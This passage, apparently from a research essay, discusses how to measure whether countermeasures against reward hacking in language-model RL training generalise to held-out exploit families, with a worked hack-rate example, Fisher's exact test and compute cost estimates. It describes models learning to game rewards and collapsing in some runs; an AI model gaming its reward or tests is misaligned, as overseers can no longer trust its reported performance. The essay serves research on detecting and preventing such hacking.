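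Rewarded hacks then become more frequent, which gives the model more of them to learn from. This feedback explains why runs with the same settings end so far apart. Without a countermeasure, the models in two of the three runs by Ward's team collapsed and solved far fewer puzzles than the starting model. Accuracy on an unseen hospital also varies a good deal between runs, but it doesn't usually split into two groups with little in between.

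Exploit families are also less clearly separated than hospitals. Djinn has 26 exploit types, while *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* divides hacks in code into 54 categories and illustrates them with 517 recorded attempts. Many of the 54 categories may be variants of one trick, so they may not solve the shortage of test domains.

EleutherAI reports this weakness in its own split. For the checkpoint study, its researchers dropped two of the 26 exploit types because they tended to produce poor problems, then used 14 for training and 10 for testing. They describe the two sets as disjoint but very similar in style, format and genre, since every item is a programming problem with some way to cheat.

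Measuring transfer would give a more principled boundary between domains. Two kinds of hack belong together if a detector trained on one recognizes the other nearly as well. By that rule, results from Beigi and colleagues' detector would put flattery and padded answers in one family and code gaming in another, so their three kinds of hacking provide about two test domains. The grouping would depend on the detector and the model, but it would be less arbitrary than a list drawn up by hand.

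### A worked example

Suppose a team compares a new countermeasure with a simple penalty. It tunes both equally on familiar exploits, then measures the hack rate on those exploits and on held-out ones.

| Training | Familiar exploits | Held-out exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | 60% | 40% |
| Simple penalty | 8% | 26% |
| New method | 3% | 25% |

On familiar exploits, the new method beats the penalty by 5 points and removes more than half of the hacking that the penalty left. On held-out exploits, it leads by 1 point and removes about 4% of what the penalty left. A paper that compared the new method only with the untreated model could truthfully report a 15-point drop on held-out exploits, but the penalty alone produces a 14-point drop.

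Selecting settings by held-out score could easily make a new method look better than the penalty when it isn't. Suppose a team tries ten settings of the new method, none of which really differs from the penalty, and their held-out hack rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the ten rates will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, below their mean. If the team picks that setting and runs the penalty at a single default setting, it will on average report a gain of 4.6 points for a method that adds nothing.

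The usual test can also underrate a method. A method with hack rates of 10% on familiar exploits and 12% on held-out ones would hack 2 percentage points more often than the penalty in the usual test, but 14 points less often on the held-out exploits. Researchers who measure only familiar exploits would discard it.

### How many runs a fair test needs

It takes enough training runs to tell whether a 1-point difference is real. Most runs end with either almost no hacking or a lot of it, so the number of runs that hack is often more informative than the average hacking rate. For example, 2 of 10 runs with the new method might end in hacking, compared with 5 of 10 with the penalty.

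Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. If the methods are equally good, the seven hacking runs fell at random among the twenty, and the probability that $x$ of them belong to the new method is

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{7}{x}\binom{13}{10-x}}{\binom{20}{10}}.$$

The probabilities are about 0.146 for two hacking runs, 0.027 for one and 0.002 for none, or 0.175 in total. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to $p\approx0.35$. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three, so the result is inconclusive. With 2 hacking runs for the new method, the difference would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the penalty had at least 8 hacking runs out of 10.

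Three runs per method can't reach that threshold, because $p$ is 0.10 even if every run with one method hacks and none with the other does. Comparing hack rates instead of counting the runs that hack can give smaller $p$-values, but only under assumptions about how the rates vary between runs, which three runs are too few to test. A study needs about 45 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 20% and a 50% risk of hacking.

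Testing this in the way that DomainBed tested images would be expensive but not out of reach. Suppose researchers build an environment with eight exploit families and hide each family in turn from the countermeasure, while leaving its loophole open to the model. Each run then gives a hack rate on seven familiar families and one held-out family. The researchers choose settings using only the reward and the familiar families. They compare five methods: no countermeasure, repair of the seven known loopholes, a penalty, screening and the new method. With ten settings for each method and three repeats, the total is

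$$8\times5\times10\times3=1{,}200\ \text{runs}.$$

A run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours, so the whole design would take 14,400 GPU-hours. Runs with a probe took 3.5 hours on five GPUs and cost about $60, or roughly $3.40 per GPU-hour. At that price the design would cost about $49,000, six times the $7,909 that Wong gives for the original project. These figures are for a 4-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps, and larger models would cost much more.

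The design produces 24 selected runs per method, about half of the 45 that the earlier calculation requires. A setting chosen on familiar families may also be wrong for an unfamiliar exploit, as happened with training-domain validation on Colored MNIST. Leave-one-family-out validation would address this second problem by hiding another family from the countermeasure in additional runs. Each of these runs can be used when either hidden family is the test family, so the 28 possible pairs add 4,200 runs and bring the total to 64,800 GPU-hours, or about $220,000.

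Dividing the compute differently would reduce the noise more. The researchers could search the ten settings once for each hidden family and method, which takes 400 runs, and then train the chosen setting ten times, which takes another 400. That is 9,600 GPU-hours, a third less than the first design, and it yields 80 final runs per method. But a lucky search could make one method look better than it is, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole search three times. Each method would still get eight separate searches, one per hidden family, so some of that luck would average out.
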